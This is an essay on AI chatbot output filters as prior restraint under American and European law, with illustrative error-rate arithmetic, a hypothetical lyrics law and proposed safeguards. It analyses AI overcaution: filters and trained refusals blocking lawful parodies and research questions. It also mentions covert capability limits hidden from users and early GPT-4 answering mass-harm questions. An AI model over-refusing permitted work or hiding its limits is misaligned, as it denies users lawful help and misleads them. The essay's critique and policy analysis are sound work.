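If unlawful outputs are rare, most of the outputs a filter blocks can be lawful even when the filter seldom makes mistakes. No company has published the real figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose a company's AI systems produce a billion outputs a day and one in 10,000 is unlawful. The filter catches 95% of the unlawful outputs and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the lawful ones.

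1. There are 100,000 unlawful outputs, of which the filter blocks 95,000.
2. There are 999.9 million lawful outputs, of which it blocks 0.5%, or about 5 million.
3. It blocks about 5.1 million outputs altogether, and about 98% of them are lawful.

In general, if *u* is the share of outputs that are unlawful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the false positive rate, the share of blocks that are wrong is *f*(1 − *u*) / [*f*(1 − *u*) + *cu*]. With the other inputs unchanged, a lower false positive rate gives these results:

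| False positive rate | Lawful outputs blocked per day | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 million | 98% |
| 0.05% | 500,000 | 84% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 51% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 10% |

Even if a filter blocks only 0.01% of lawful outputs, about half of its blocks are wrong. To reduce that share to a tenth of all blocks, the filter could block only about one lawful output in 95,000.

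The result depends heavily on how common unlawful outputs are. If one output in 100 were unlawful, as might be true of an image tool that many people use to make fake nudes of others, about 34% of the original filter's blocks would be wrong. The same filter could therefore be tolerable in one product and very wasteful in another.

A user who receives ten lawful replies a day would lose about 18 a year at a false positive rate of 0.5%, and about one every three years at 0.01%. Many people would accept those losses to block weapons instructions, though perhaps not to stop a chatbot from quoting a song's chorus. Real errors cluster, as they did with Fable 5, so a biology teacher might lose far more than 18 replies a year while an accountant lost none.

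### What the published figures leave out

The measured rates don't fit directly into this formula. Test designers choose prompts that confuse models, so a 30% refusal rate on these tests does not mean 30% of ordinary lawful requests fail. Company figures come from real traffic, but they use different units. Anthropic's 5% for Fable 5 is a share of sessions, which may contain dozens of requests, while its 0.05% for the weapons classifier is the share of traffic flagged.

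Companies also measure errors against their own policies rather than the law. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defined false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". As a safety margin, the company also deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Its error count may exclude these blocks.

Blocked drafts are the largest gap in the evidence. When YouTube blocks a video, the uploader still has the file and can show it to a lawyer. A chatbot user never sees the blocked draft, so neither the user nor a researcher can judge whether it was lawful. In June 2026, some Fable 5 users could not tell that a safeguard had been triggered. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company gave up these hidden limits after AI researchers accused it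 of secret sabotage. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said that invisible safeguards had let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives", but that they were "the wrong tradeoff". Users could not test the claim about false positives.

AI companies are better placed to measure how often their filters block lawful material. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. It could have independent lawyers check a random sample, as researchers would need to do for upload filters. If a classifier stepped in before the model had written anything, the company would first have to generate the missing reply.

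## Does the analogy between these cases and AI output filters hold?

The analogy holds fairly well for filters that a state requires, but poorly for filters that a company chooses to use. AI outputs differ from newspapers, films and uploaded videos in several ways, but most of these differences affect how a court could review a state-required filter, not the reasons for reviewing it.

The closest recent scholarship deals with related subjects. *The digital prior restraint* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) analyses upload filters, while Mark and Scher consider licences for AI models and secrecy rules for AI research. Applying the cases to a chatbot's output filter therefore requires inferring from rulings on other subjects.

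### Why the comparison is attractive

An automated filter screens a post before anyone can read it. Llansó, van Hoboken and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Content Moderation, and Freedom of Expression*, call this "the very definition of prior restraint/censorship". Writing about social media, they argue that legislators should neither require filters nor make liability protection depend on them. They prefer voluntary filters with safeguards for users. They note that most people accept advance screening for malware, spam and child abuse images, but warn against applying the same logic to other speech.

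Vargas Penagos defines an upload filter by when it checks content, whatever technology it uses. The article lists features that such filters share with older prior restraints. The person whose speech is blocked has to start any challenge, the challenge takes time, and the decision to block rests on a guess about future harm. All of this applies to the refused parody. The classifier estimated a probability, and the user has to find out whether anyone will hear a complaint.

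Chatbot users rarely have an appeal comparable to the one Facebook users have. Vargas Penagos reports that in the last quarter of 2024 Meta acted on 66.6 million Facebook posts under its rules on nudity and sexual activity. Users appealed 3.1 million of these decisions, and Meta restored about 1.3 million posts (roughly 42%) as a result. The figures cover all moderation under those rules, including removals after publication.

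*Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) explains why companies under pressure block too much. Governments used to threaten speakers directly, but now they often threaten the company that carries the speech. The state tells company A to block speaker B or pay a fine, and A, which has little to gain from B's speech, blocks anything doubtful. Balkin calls this collateral censorship and thinks it has "many features of a prior restraint", though it differs from the classic kind because private staff and algorithms make the decisions and some posts appear briefly before removal. The second difference often disappears with an output filter, since the user may see nothing at all.

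RealClearWire's *Senate's Rush to Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026), an opinion piece on a US Senate bill called the GUARD Act, makes the same prediction about chatbots. It argues that developers cannot predict every output and would have to filter more speech than the bill targets. Minnesota's nudification law also creates incentives to filter more than it targets.

None of this answers Jeffries's complaint that courts apply the term "prior restraint" to measures with little in common. The comparison is useful only if output filters share the features that made judges distrust those measures, and there are six main reasons to doubt that they do.

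### No person wrote the text

In *Near*, *Freedman* and *Poland v Parliament*, people wanted others to see something they had made. When a chatbot withholds a parody, no author loses a work. The draft may have existed for only a second, and another attempt would produce a different one.

But the case against censorship does not depend entirely on authors. Bassini lists three common reasons for protecting speech: it helps people fulfil themselves, supports democracy and advances the search for truth. He adds a fourth, distrust of governments that interfere with speech, and argues that it applies equally whether a person or a machine produced the words. That distrust underlies much of the law on prior restraint, including Blackstone's objection to licensing. A reader like the one in *Lamont* also loses access to the text, no matter who or what wrote it.

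The analogy is harder to apply to procedure, because the blocked output may no longer exist. The *Freedman* safeguards assume that a judge can watch the film. If the AI company has deleted the draft, the judge has nothing to examine, and a regenerated draft might be lawful even if the first was not. This weakens the American analogy, which also depends on courts accepting the reader's claim to a right to receive information. The European analogy is less affected, because Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 11 of the EU Charter expressly protect receiving information, and the Court of Justice reviewed Article 17 of the Copyright Directive without examining any particular upload.

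### The user can try again

A user whose request for a parody is blocked can rephrase it, try another chatbot or write the parody alone, whereas the publishers of the *Saturday Press* risked jail if they tried to publish again.

When the state restricts speech, American courts give little weight to whether the speaker could use another venue. In *Southeastern Promotions v. Conrad* (1975), Chattanooga had refused to let a promoter stage the musical *Hair* in a city-run theatre. The Supreme Court held that this was a prior restraint, even if the promoter could have hired a private theatre.

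The European Court of Human Rights pays more attention to alternatives. In *Akdeniz v. Turkey* (2014), it rejected a complaint from a user of two music websites blocked over copyright, partly because he could easily find music elsewhere. The professors in *Cengiz* won because YouTube had no real equivalent. A complaint to the court that one chatbot refused to provide one song would therefore be weak.

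Users' ability to try again matters less when a law requires the filter, because a statute normally covers every company and the next chatbot will refuse too. A law can also prevent users from rephrasing. FIRE describes a New York bill, S 5668, that would require certain companion chatbots to shut down for 24 hours whenever they detect that a user may be considering self-harm. Even without such a rule, users who don't know what triggered a refusal have to guess, and may learn to avoid the subject. The ability to try again weakens the analogy to the European cases for individual complaints, especially about a single company's filter, but hardly affects the analogy to American prior restraint law.

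### The conversation is private

Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, argues that chatbots are "interactive and personalized, not public square platforms". He concludes that legislators can require age checks, parental controls and transparency, which he describes as content-neutral measures, without violating the First Amendment. An output filter selects replies by their content, so his conclusion would not cover it even if he is right about those measures.

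Both bodies of law also protect private communication. Lamont's copy of the *Peking Review* came by post, and the order in *Scarlet* concerned files that customers sent directly to each other. Privacy can also make filtering more objectionable, because the company has to inspect a conversation that the user thought nobody else would read. Vargas Penagos points out that such monitoring interferes with privacy and can discourage people from speaking.

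A private reply also usually does less damage than a public post because fewer people read it, which is a reason to block less in advance. If the user later posts a reply containing a false accusation, the victim can sue over the post. However, the Strasbourg court gives the most protection to the press and other publications on topical issues, so a limerick that one person requests for fun may receive less. Overall, the private setting does little to weaken either analogy.

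### The company is closer to an author than a host

Balkin's account of collateral censorship has an exception that could cover chatbots. He sees no special problem with holding one party liable for another's speech when both belong to the same firm, or when the first publishes the second. Newspapers are liable for what their reporters write, and the law assumes a newspaper has an interest in defending its own articles. Bassini similarly notes that AI systems help produce content that no third party has created, which makes their providers look more like editors than hosts. On this view, holding an AI company liable for its chatbot's replies is ordinary publisher's liability.

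However, the assumption about incentives does not fit AI companies well. Even if a company is legally the author of a reply, its incentives are closer to those of Rhode Island's book distributors. A newspaper has chosen to run its investigation and may go to court to defend it, whereas nobody at an AI company chose the reply, and the company loses almost no money by blocking it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reply earns a tenth of a cent and carries a one-in-a-million risk of a $10,000 penalty. The expected penalty is one cent, ten times what the reply earns, so the company saves money by blocking the reply even though it is almost certainly lawful.

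*Machine Manipulation* offers another reason to doubt the comparison with newspapers. It argues that a social media platform that hands editorial decisions to AI gives up control over them, and so deserves less First Amendment protection. If the same applies to chatbots, the company's own First Amendment claim is weaker and the user's becomes more important.

In the United States, treating the company as an author mostly changes which precedents apply. *Bantam Books* and *Pappert* become less relevant because they involved intermediaries, but *Near* remains relevant because it involved a publisher. Balkin points out that in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court accepted that newspapers are liable as publishers and still gave them constitutional protection in libel cases. The distinction between authors and intermediaries matters more in Europe, where judges have not yet extended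 the protections written for intermediaries to companies that count as authors.

### A refusal may come from training

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes a separate filter with a simple formula. The model produces a draft *y* in response to a prompt, and the guardrail *G* turns it into the text that the user receives:

*y′* = *G*(*y*)

If the company keeps both *y* and *y′*, a reviewer can count the lawful drafts that the filter blocked. The reviewer can also rerun the same drafts at another filter setting to see how many would pass. Some commercial filters already have adjustable settings. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists one from Google with four categories of harmful content and five blocking thresholds.

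A model trained to refuse produces the refusal as its first draft, so there is no blocked text to compare it with. A reviewer could give the same prompts to an earlier version of the model, but the two versions will differ in many other ways.

This weakens both analogies more than the other differences do. *Freedman* requires the censor to take a particular decision to court, and the complaint procedure in *Poland v Parliament* reverses a particular block. Neither works well if nobody can find the decision. But training does not change who is responsible. If a law leaves a company no choice but to make its chatbot refuse, the law has caused the refusal, whichever technique the company used. Courts that applied safeguards only to separate filters would also give companies a reason to use training instead. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*,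 urge courts to consider which technical designs their rulings will encourage.

A court could still test a trained model on a sample of lawful requests. But Llansó and colleagues point out that engineers judge an automated system by its overall performance, while courts protecting fundamental rights usually ask what happened to one person. A model that refuses 1% of lawful satire might pass the engineers' test, but a user whose satirical poem it refused would still have no explanation.

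### Some harms cannot wait for a penalty

Lyons (2026) argues in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that many AI outputs deserve First Amendment protection, but that the law can still punish outputs whose content falls outside it. Damages may be enough for a false accusation, but they are little use if a chatbot has explained how to make a nerve agent, because no judgment can make the user forget the method. Such an answer is a real possibility. Henderson and colleagues recount that OpenAI's testers found early versions of GPT-4 readily answered questions such as how to kill the most people with one dollar.

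The older cases already allow for harms of this kind. Hughes gave the example of troopship sailing dates, which a newspaper could not take back, and Article 10 allows restrictions to prevent crime. The urgency of a harm helps a state justify a filter, but the filter is still a prior restraint, so urgency weakens neither analogy. Urgency also justifies only filters aimed at such harms. It does not justify a filter for copied lyrics, because a record company can be compensated for the copying.

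Even after a chatbot answers a question about weapons, the user still needs materials, skill and time to act on the answer, and the police may intervene. But the state can no longer keep the information from that person.

### A state blocks criticism of its governor

Suppose an American state agency orders every chatbot company to block replies that insult the governor or accuse him of corruption. A user asks for a comic poem about the governor's habit of giving road contracts to friends, and the chatbot refuses.

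This is very close to *Near*, where officials used the law to silence a newspaper that had attacked them. The order forbids certain communications in advance, as the definition in *Alexander* requires, and no court has found the accusations false. The state would have to overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints and almost certainly could not. FIRE takes a similar position on the New York bill, arguing that the First Amendment protects chatbot speech, like other expression, from regulation by a government that considers it misleading or harmful. That argument is too broad if it covers proven defamation, but it applies to a poem about road contracts.

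The six differences would not help the state much. Readers lose the poem even though no person wrote it, and they can't turn to another chatbot because every other one is under the same order. If a company complied by retraining its model, the user would find it harder to prove what had happened, but the order would still be the cause. The governor can sue for libel afterwards, so protecting his reputation does not require blocking the poem in advance.

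A European court would accept that protecting reputation is a legitimate aim, then ask whether the block was necessary. It would probably find that the order went too far, because a company could obey it only by deciding which accusations were insulting or true. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, the Court of Justice refused to let orders require hosts to make that kind of independent assessment.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. A ban on the governor's name meets this condition, because the program only has to search for the name. A ban on false accusations is much less likely to meet it, because the text of an accusation seldom reveals whether it is true. The state could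 therefore enforce the cruder rule perfectly, but that rule would also block news reports and praise. The theorem does not cover how often a real filter makes mistakes, so it does not rule out a filter that distinguishes "adequately" between lawful and unlawful replies.

A much narrower order might survive. If a trial established that the governor had not taken a particular bribe, a European judge could probably forbid a company from repeating the accusation. American courts are divided on whether to allow such orders.

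### A company blocks instructions for making a pathogen

Suppose an AI company, under no legal pressure, blocks detailed help with making a virus more contagious. Its filter also refuses a harmless question from a vaccine researcher who works on the same virus.

The analogy fails here because no state has restrained any speech. The filter could block far too much without raising an issue under *Near* or *Poland v Parliament*.

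If a state required the same filter, the analogy would apply and the state would have to justify the restriction. To avoid this, the state could argue that instructions are tools, not speech. Mark and Scher describe the mixed success of that argument in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a cryptographer challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence to export his encryption software. A federal trial court agreed that his code was speech and that the rule was a prior restraint. Courts have since considered how far a piece of software communicates ideas and how far it merely performs a function. A written explanation of a laboratory method conveys ideas to a reader, so a court would probably treat it as speech.

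Mark and Scher think that to classify AI research, a government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A single answer about a virus might fail that test because many steps remain before anyone is hurt. Hand's formula, which the Supreme Court used in *Nebraska Press*, suits the problem better. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each detailed answer adds a one-in-ten-million chance of an outbreak that kills a million people. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths per answer, or 1,000 deaths for 10,000 answers. The court would then ask how much of that risk the filter removes. It may remove little if the method is in any university library, but it could remove a great deal if the chatbot's help makes the difference between failure and success.

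The state would also have to account for the researcher. Matching replies against a list of forbidden texts would not be enough, because a model can work out dangerous methods that were never in its training data. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a model for designing cancer drugs might be able to describe a new neurotoxin. The company would therefore need a classifier, which will make mistakes on related subjects. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* warns that even a filter that stops every unsafe output could create risk through what else it blocks. It could delay a vaccine, for example. A court might still uphold a narrow requirement, particularly if verified researchers could bypass the filter.

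The legal result depends heavily on whether the state or the company decided to block the output. If the company blocked jokes about the governor because its chief executive admired him, users would lose the same poem as under the state's order, but American constitutional law would give them no remedy. European users might have slightly stronger arguments under the Digital Services Act, if it covers chatbots, or under the European Court of Human Rights ruling on the family evicted over their satellite dish.

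## What safeguards would the cases require of a mandated AI output filter?

The American and European cases point to nine safeguards for a filter that the law requires AI companies to run. No single case demands all nine, and no court has applied them to a chatbot. Most are practical. The hardest to provide is a prompt court ruling, because a popular chatbot could block more replies in a day than judges could review.

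### A parody without safeguards

Suppose a law requires every chatbot company to block lyrics on a list kept by a collecting society, an organisation that licenses songs on behalf of their writers. A company pays €10,000 each time a user receives a listed lyric. A tenant asks a chatbot for a parody of a listed love song, with new words about her landlord and one line of the original chorus kept so that people recognise the song.

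If the law contains no safeguards, this could happen:

1. The society adds the song to its list. Nobody checks whether the society controls the song or whether it is still in copyright.
2. The law does not define how much of a lyric counts, so the company blocks any reply that shares six words in a row with a listed song.
3. The chatbot writes the parody. The filter finds the unchanged line, deletes the draft and shows a message that the chatbot can't help.
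4. The tenant cannot tell whether the song, the landlord or something else caused the refusal. She has nobody to complain to, and other chatbots refuse too because the same law covers them.

The nine safeguards would change most of these steps.

| Safeguard | Main source | Could the lyrics law provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| A precise category of banned output | *Poland v Parliament*, *Yıldırım* | Yes, by fixing a length |
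| Specific information from the complainant | *Poland v Parliament* | Yes |
| Proof by whoever wants the block | *Freedman* | For each song, but not for each reply |
| A filter that adequately separates lawful from unlawful outputs | *Poland v Parliament* | Yes, for long copies |
| Room for quotation and parody | *Poland v Parliament* | Mostly |
| No duty to monitor everything | *Scarlet*, *Glawischnig-Piesczek* | Yes |
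| Notice of the block and the reason | *Flavus*, Digital Services Act | Yes, if a separate filter made the block |
| A quick complaint with human review | *Poland v Parliament* | Yes |
| A prompt court ruling | *Freedman* | Only for the few users who go to court |

An American court might require fewer safeguards in a copyright case, since copyright law has its own protections for speech, such as fair use. But under a filter mandate, the state would order every company to filter in advance, which is closer to Pennsylvania's website blocking in *Pappert* than to a songwriter suing over one copied song.

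### What the society would have to show

The lyrics law is precise about which songs it covers but not about how much of a song a reply may contain. In *Poland v Parliament* (reproduced in full by IPPT, an online collection of intellectual property rulings), the Court of Justice required a law of this kind to state the circumstances and conditions in which a measure may be used. The legislature could meet this requirement by banning only passages that match at least 60 consecutive words of a listed song, disregarding trivial differences such as spelling. Software can apply that rule without making a legal judgment, and the tenant's parody would easily pass.

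A 60-word limit would let some copying through. Someone could ask for a 300-word lyric in six pieces of 50 words. The filter could add up the pieces within one conversation, but a determined user would start a new one. Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe accepted that some infringing uploads would get through in the same way, because a democratic society cannot demand "zero risk" of infringement if this would block a significant amount of lawful material (point 184).

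A legislature would find it much harder to write a precise rule for other subjects. "Harmful advice" can't be measured by anything like a word count, and even "instructions for making a weapon" leaves a company to decide when an explanation of chemistry counts as instructions.

The society would also have to supply each song's lyrics, evidence that it controls the rights and the date when copyright ends. Under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, a notice reporting unlawful material to a host should include similar details, including the material's exact web address. A reply that the chatbot has not written yet has no address, so the company would need the lyrics to know what to look for. Collecting societies already hold most of this information because they need it to pay songwriters.

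*Freedman* put the burden of proof on the censor. Applied strictly, that rule would make the society prove that the tenant's parody infringes before anyone could block it. The society can prove in advance that it controls a song, but not that a future reply will infringe. European law is more flexible, since Saugmandsgaard Øe would let a platform presume that a near-complete copy is unlawful. A lyrics law could combine the two approaches by making the society prove its rights to each song and limiting automatic blocks to long copies, which are very likely to infringe. For anything shorter, the society would have to sue after the reply appeared.

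### What the filter could block

A filter that looks for 60-word matches should separate lawful from unlawful replies fairly well, because few parodies or reviews need to quote that much of the original in one piece. A written parody is easier to distinguish from a copy than a parody sung over the original backing track, because it replaces most of the original words.

The law would still need to protect quotation and parody explicitly. The EU's compulsory exceptions for uploads may not be enough, because they cover "content generated by" the users themselves. A court could decide that the tenant did not generate a song that a chatbot wrote for her. The Munich judges in the *GEMA* case thought that a model could not produce a pastiche. The legislature could avoid the problem by stating that the exceptions apply to an AI output if they would apply to the same words written by the user.

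Some lawful parodies will exceed the limit. If the tenant wants to keep a whole 65-word chorus and rewrite only the verses, the filter will block the result. Senftleben argues in Wolters Kluwer that uploaders must be able to flag lawful uses. By the same reasoning, the filter could let her mark the request as a parody. People who wanted free lyrics would soon learn to do the same, so the flag should have limits. As in Germany, the filter could release a flagged reply that contains less than half of the song and still block one that contains more.

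A mandated AI output filter should not copy the German rule that a platform tells the copyright holder when it publishes a flagged upload. That notice is reasonable for uploads because they are public, but if an AI company gave it, the copyright holder would learn what people had asked for in private. The company could instead keep a record for auditors, without users' names.

The ban on general monitoring would be fairly easy to respect. The filter would compare every draft reply with the list, but in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* the Court of Justice accepted similar searches for specified material. The law could not require the company to look for copyright infringement in general. It also should not require the company to store all users' conversations, since the filter needs only the draft reply and the list.

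Maryland let cinemas show newsreels without submitting them to the censors, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Freedman*. A legislature could likewise exempt whole groups of AI replies from filtering, such as those written for schools or news organisations. This would help people who often quote material in their work, though the AI company would have to check who they were.

### What the user should learn after a block

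Like two of the publishers in *Flavus*, a user who gets a chatbot's standard refusal does not know what to change. A matching tool has the information for a better notice because it has found the match. The notice could show the tenant that 65 consecutive words came from a named song, that the lyrics law required the block, and how to complain.

A classifier can give only a category and a score, and if a model is trained to refuse, the company may be unable to give a reason for a refusal. The legislature would therefore have to require a separate filter for the listed songs and forbid companies to comply by training their models to avoid those songs. An inspector could check for such training by switching off the filter and asking the model for parodies of listed songs.

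Detailed reasons would be unwise for some other filters. For example, telling someone which sentence triggered a weapons filter would help that person rephrase the request. The company could tell the user only the general subject and let an independent reviewer see the full explanation.

The company would also have to keep the blocked draft for a reviewer. Storing it for 30 days would be enough for most complaints. Blocked drafts can contain private information, so the user should be able to delete them sooner.

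### A million blocks a day

*Freedman* allows a final restraint only after a judge has heard both sides. In *Teitel Film v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a Chicago film ordinance failed this test because it gave the censors 50 to 57 days before they had to go to court and did not guarantee a prompt decision from the judge.

Suppose chatbots under the lyrics law block a million replies a day. Spending one minute on each would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly 2,400 judges working seven hours every day, and would leave no time for hearings. Speed would also be a problem, because people don't plan chatbot requests weeks ahead the way cinemas plan their films.

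Complaints would be more manageable. If users disputed 0.5% of the blocks, as they do with YouTube's Content ID, the companies would receive 5,000 complaints a day. About 60 reviewers could handle them at five minutes each. If 1% of those complaints went to court, judges would receive 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. A specialised tribunal with simple procedures might cope with that.

An American court could conclude that the law is unconstitutional. Nothing in *Freedman* exempts a state that censors on a large scale from the safeguards. This objection is serious, and it would be stronger against a filter for political falsehoods than against one for copied songs. But if courts applied it to every filter, a state could not require AI companies to block even the clearest instructions for a chemical weapon unless a judge had seen each reply.

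### Reviewing the rule instead of the reply

A court could instead review the legal rule, the list of songs and the filter's threshold, which together determine every block. *Poland v Parliament* offers some support for this approach, because the Court of Justice reviewed Article 17 without looking at any upload and left later courts free to examine particular platforms' measures. Saugmandsgaard Øe also wanted public authorities to supervise match thresholds.

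American cases offer weaker support for having a court approve the list. The judge in *Kingsley Books* also ruled before the ban took effect, but that judge had the actual books. The licensing scheme that Mark and Scher discuss would bring a decision about a whole AI model before a court, but no American court has accepted that as a substitute for reviewing particular speech.

For the lyrics law, the review could work like this:

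1. The society applies to a tribunal to list its songs. The tribunal checks a random sample and holds hearings on any song that somebody disputes.
2. An independent laboratory runs the filter at several thresholds on replies that copyright lawyers have already classified as lawful or unlawful.
3. A judge hears the society, the company and an organisation representing users, then approves a threshold or rejects the filter.
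4. The company publishes its error rates, and outside auditors check them.
5. The approval expires after a year, or sooner if errors exceed a fixed limit.

The users' organisation is essential because without it, nobody might argue for the tenant. The society wants more blocking, and the company mainly wants to avoid penalties.

The judge would have specific test results to weigh. Suppose, with invented figures, that the laboratory tests 1,000 unlawful copies and 1,000 lawful parodies. A limit of 60 words blocks 900 copies and 5 parodies, while a limit of 10 words blocks 990 copies and 400 parodies. The stricter limit would therefore stop 90 more copies but also block 395 more parodies, which would be hard to justify for song lyrics. A judge might accept a similar trade-off for weapons instructions.

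### What auditors would need to measure

Auditors should report separate false positive rates for the uses most at risk, including parodies, reviews and songs in the public domain, because an overall rate can hide frequent blocking of a rare use. Suppose a chatbot writes a million lawful replies, of which 100 are parodies of listed songs, and the filter blocks 60 of the parodies and nothing else. The overall false positive rate is only 0.006%, but the rate for parodies is 60%.

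Auditors would also need large samples. If a filter wrongly blocked 0.01% of lawful replies, auditors who tested 1,000 lawful replies would probably find no errors. If they tested 30,000 chosen at random, they would have about a 5% chance of finding none, since 0.9999^30,000 is about 0.05. Finding no errors in a sample of that size would therefore let them be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.01%.

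The sample has to include replies the filter allowed and come from real use, because a company could tune its filter to pass a fixed set of test questions. Auditors would have to repeat the test after a major change to the chatbot, since a new model may write longer quotations even if the filter has not changed.

An auditor can measure a filter's errors without publishing its code, and the 60-word rule would be public anyway. This weakens the objection companies may raise that audits would reveal trade secrets. The objection is more reasonable for classifiers, since a very detailed report could help people evade them.

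### What the user loses

Reviewing the system protects users as a group, but it can leave an individual without a remedy. If the judge accepts a filter that wrongly blocks 5 of 1,000 song parodies, five people lose lawful work even though the company has followed the rules. Under *Freedman*, each of them would have received a decision on their own text.

The test can also miss unusual uses. Laboratories build samples from the kinds of request they already know, so the filter might wrongly block the first people to try a new form of satire far more often than the published rate.

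Review of the system should therefore supplement individual complaints, not replace them, because *Poland v Parliament* relied on both kinds of protection. Successful complaints should also affect other users. If a reviewer lets the tenant keep her chorus, the company should check whether the same threshold is blocking similar parodies, and the tribunal should be able to change that threshold.

Even then, she may get her song a day late. The delay hardly matters for a joke about a landlord, but it could matter for a parody about tomorrow's election. The tribunal could set a shorter deadline for topical material, or require companies to release topical replies immediately if they contain less than half of the original song.

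### The same request with the safeguards

With all these rules in place, the tenant's request would go differently:

1. The tribunal has confirmed that the society controls the song, and a judge has approved the 60-word threshold.
2. The company may not refuse merely because the request names a listed song, so the chatbot writes the parody.
3. The filter finds one matching line of eight words and lets the reply through within a fraction of a second.
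4. If she asks to keep the 65-word chorus, the filter blocks the draft and tells her why. She marks it as a parody, and the filter releases it because it contains less than half of the song.
5. If a later version contains more than half, the block stays. She can ask for a person to look at the draft, who must answer within a day, and she can take a refusal to the tribunal.

The society can still sue if it believes a released parody infringes. It would have to find the parody first, which will usually mean waiting until someone publishes it. A court could then judge the harm more easily, because it could see whether anyone was using the parody as a substitute for the song.

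Most requests would end at step 3 and need no human decision. The main costs would be documenting the list, which would fall to the society, and reviewers and audits, which companies would pay for. Small companies might struggle with this expense, so the law could let them share an approved filter. But if every chatbot used the same filter, they would all make the same mistakes.

### Do European users already have these rights?

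The Digital Services Act gives European users several of these rights against social media platforms, but most of them probably do not cover a chatbot's refusal. The Act imposes more duties on some kinds of service than on others (Council of the EU, 2022).

| Duty | Who has it | Does it cover the refused parody? |
|---|---|---|
| Apply restrictions with regard to users' rights; publish indicators of filter accuracy and error | Intermediaries, with an exemption from reporting for most small firms | Doubtful |
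| Give reasons for a restriction | Hosts | Probably not |
| Handle complaints under qualified staff; take part in out-of-court settlement | Online platforms, except most small firms | Probably not |
| Assess and reduce risks to free expression | Very large platforms and search engines | Possibly, for ChatGPT from January 2027 |

The Act is hard to apply here because it was written for material that users provide. A host must give reasons when it restricts something because "the information provided by the recipient" is unlawful or breaks its terms, but the tenant's blocked parody came from the model. She would have a better argument if the company had blocked her prompt, since she provided it. She would still have to persuade a court that refusing one request counts as restricting her information or suspending part of the service.

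Article 14(4)'s duty to respect users' fundamental rights has the same weakness. It applies to restrictions on information that users provide, so it may cover a filter on prompts but not one on replies. That would be odd, because a company can use either filter to block the same parody.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is partly a host. They accept that its replies do not meet the definition of hosting, but think that stored prompts do. They also think that custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, meet the definition of an online platform when shared publicly.

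If they are right, OpenAI must explain its decision when it removes a custom GPT that a user has published for writing parodies. It must also let the user complain free of charge for at least six months, and it cannot leave the decision on the complaint entirely to software. The user can then go to a certified settlement body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The body's decision does not bind OpenAI, but OpenAI pays the fees if the user wins. If ChatGPT refuses to write a single parody, the user probably has none of these rights.

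The newest duties follow from the European Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with them, and they did not yet apply in early December 2026.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Ordinary chat does not always involve a search, and it is unclear how far the duties extend to it. They think OpenAI may have to assess chat as a "related system". Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT can count as a search engine even when it answers without searching the web. On a narrower reading, the tenant's protection could depend on whether the software looked up the song before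 it refused.

The risk assessment is probably the most useful of the new duties for limiting over-blocking. OpenAI will have to consider harm to freedom of expression and information at least once a year, including harm from its own content moderation, and take reasonable measures to reduce it. The duty's wording covers information regardless of who provided it. Independent auditors will check OpenAI's compliance, and approved researchers will be able to request data on serious risks. They could ask how often ChatGPT wrongly refuses parodies, which OpenAI's public pages do not show.

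None of this would give the tenant a decision on her song. A legislature that passed a lyrics law could not rely on the Digital Services Act for the missing safeguards and would have to write them into the law itself.

### Safeguards that companies could adopt themselves

Companies could provide many of the same safeguards for voluntary filters. The simplest is a notice that says the reply was blocked, rather than lost to a technical fault, and names the policy involved. The next simplest is a button that lets the user send the blocked draft to a human reviewer. A company could also let users say that they want a parody or a quotation, and apply a different blocking threshold to those requests.

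Companies that already measure error rates by subject could publish them with little extra work. Outside audits would make the figures more credible. An AI company could also promise to test how many more lawful replies a stricter filter would block before adopting it.

A company would have commercial reasons to adopt some of these safeguards. People who use a chatbot for work may leave if it keeps refusing harmless requests, and reviewed complaints give engineers real examples for retraining the filter. These reasons are weaker for uses that earn little money, so a company might take only weeks to fix a filter that interrupts programmers but leave one that blocks song parodies unfixed for years.

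Court approval makes little sense for a filter that no law requires, and some safeguards would need changes. For example, a company that blocks weapons instructions should not show the blocked draft to the user who complains. It could instead give the draft to an outside expert, and offer verified researchers a less restrictive service.
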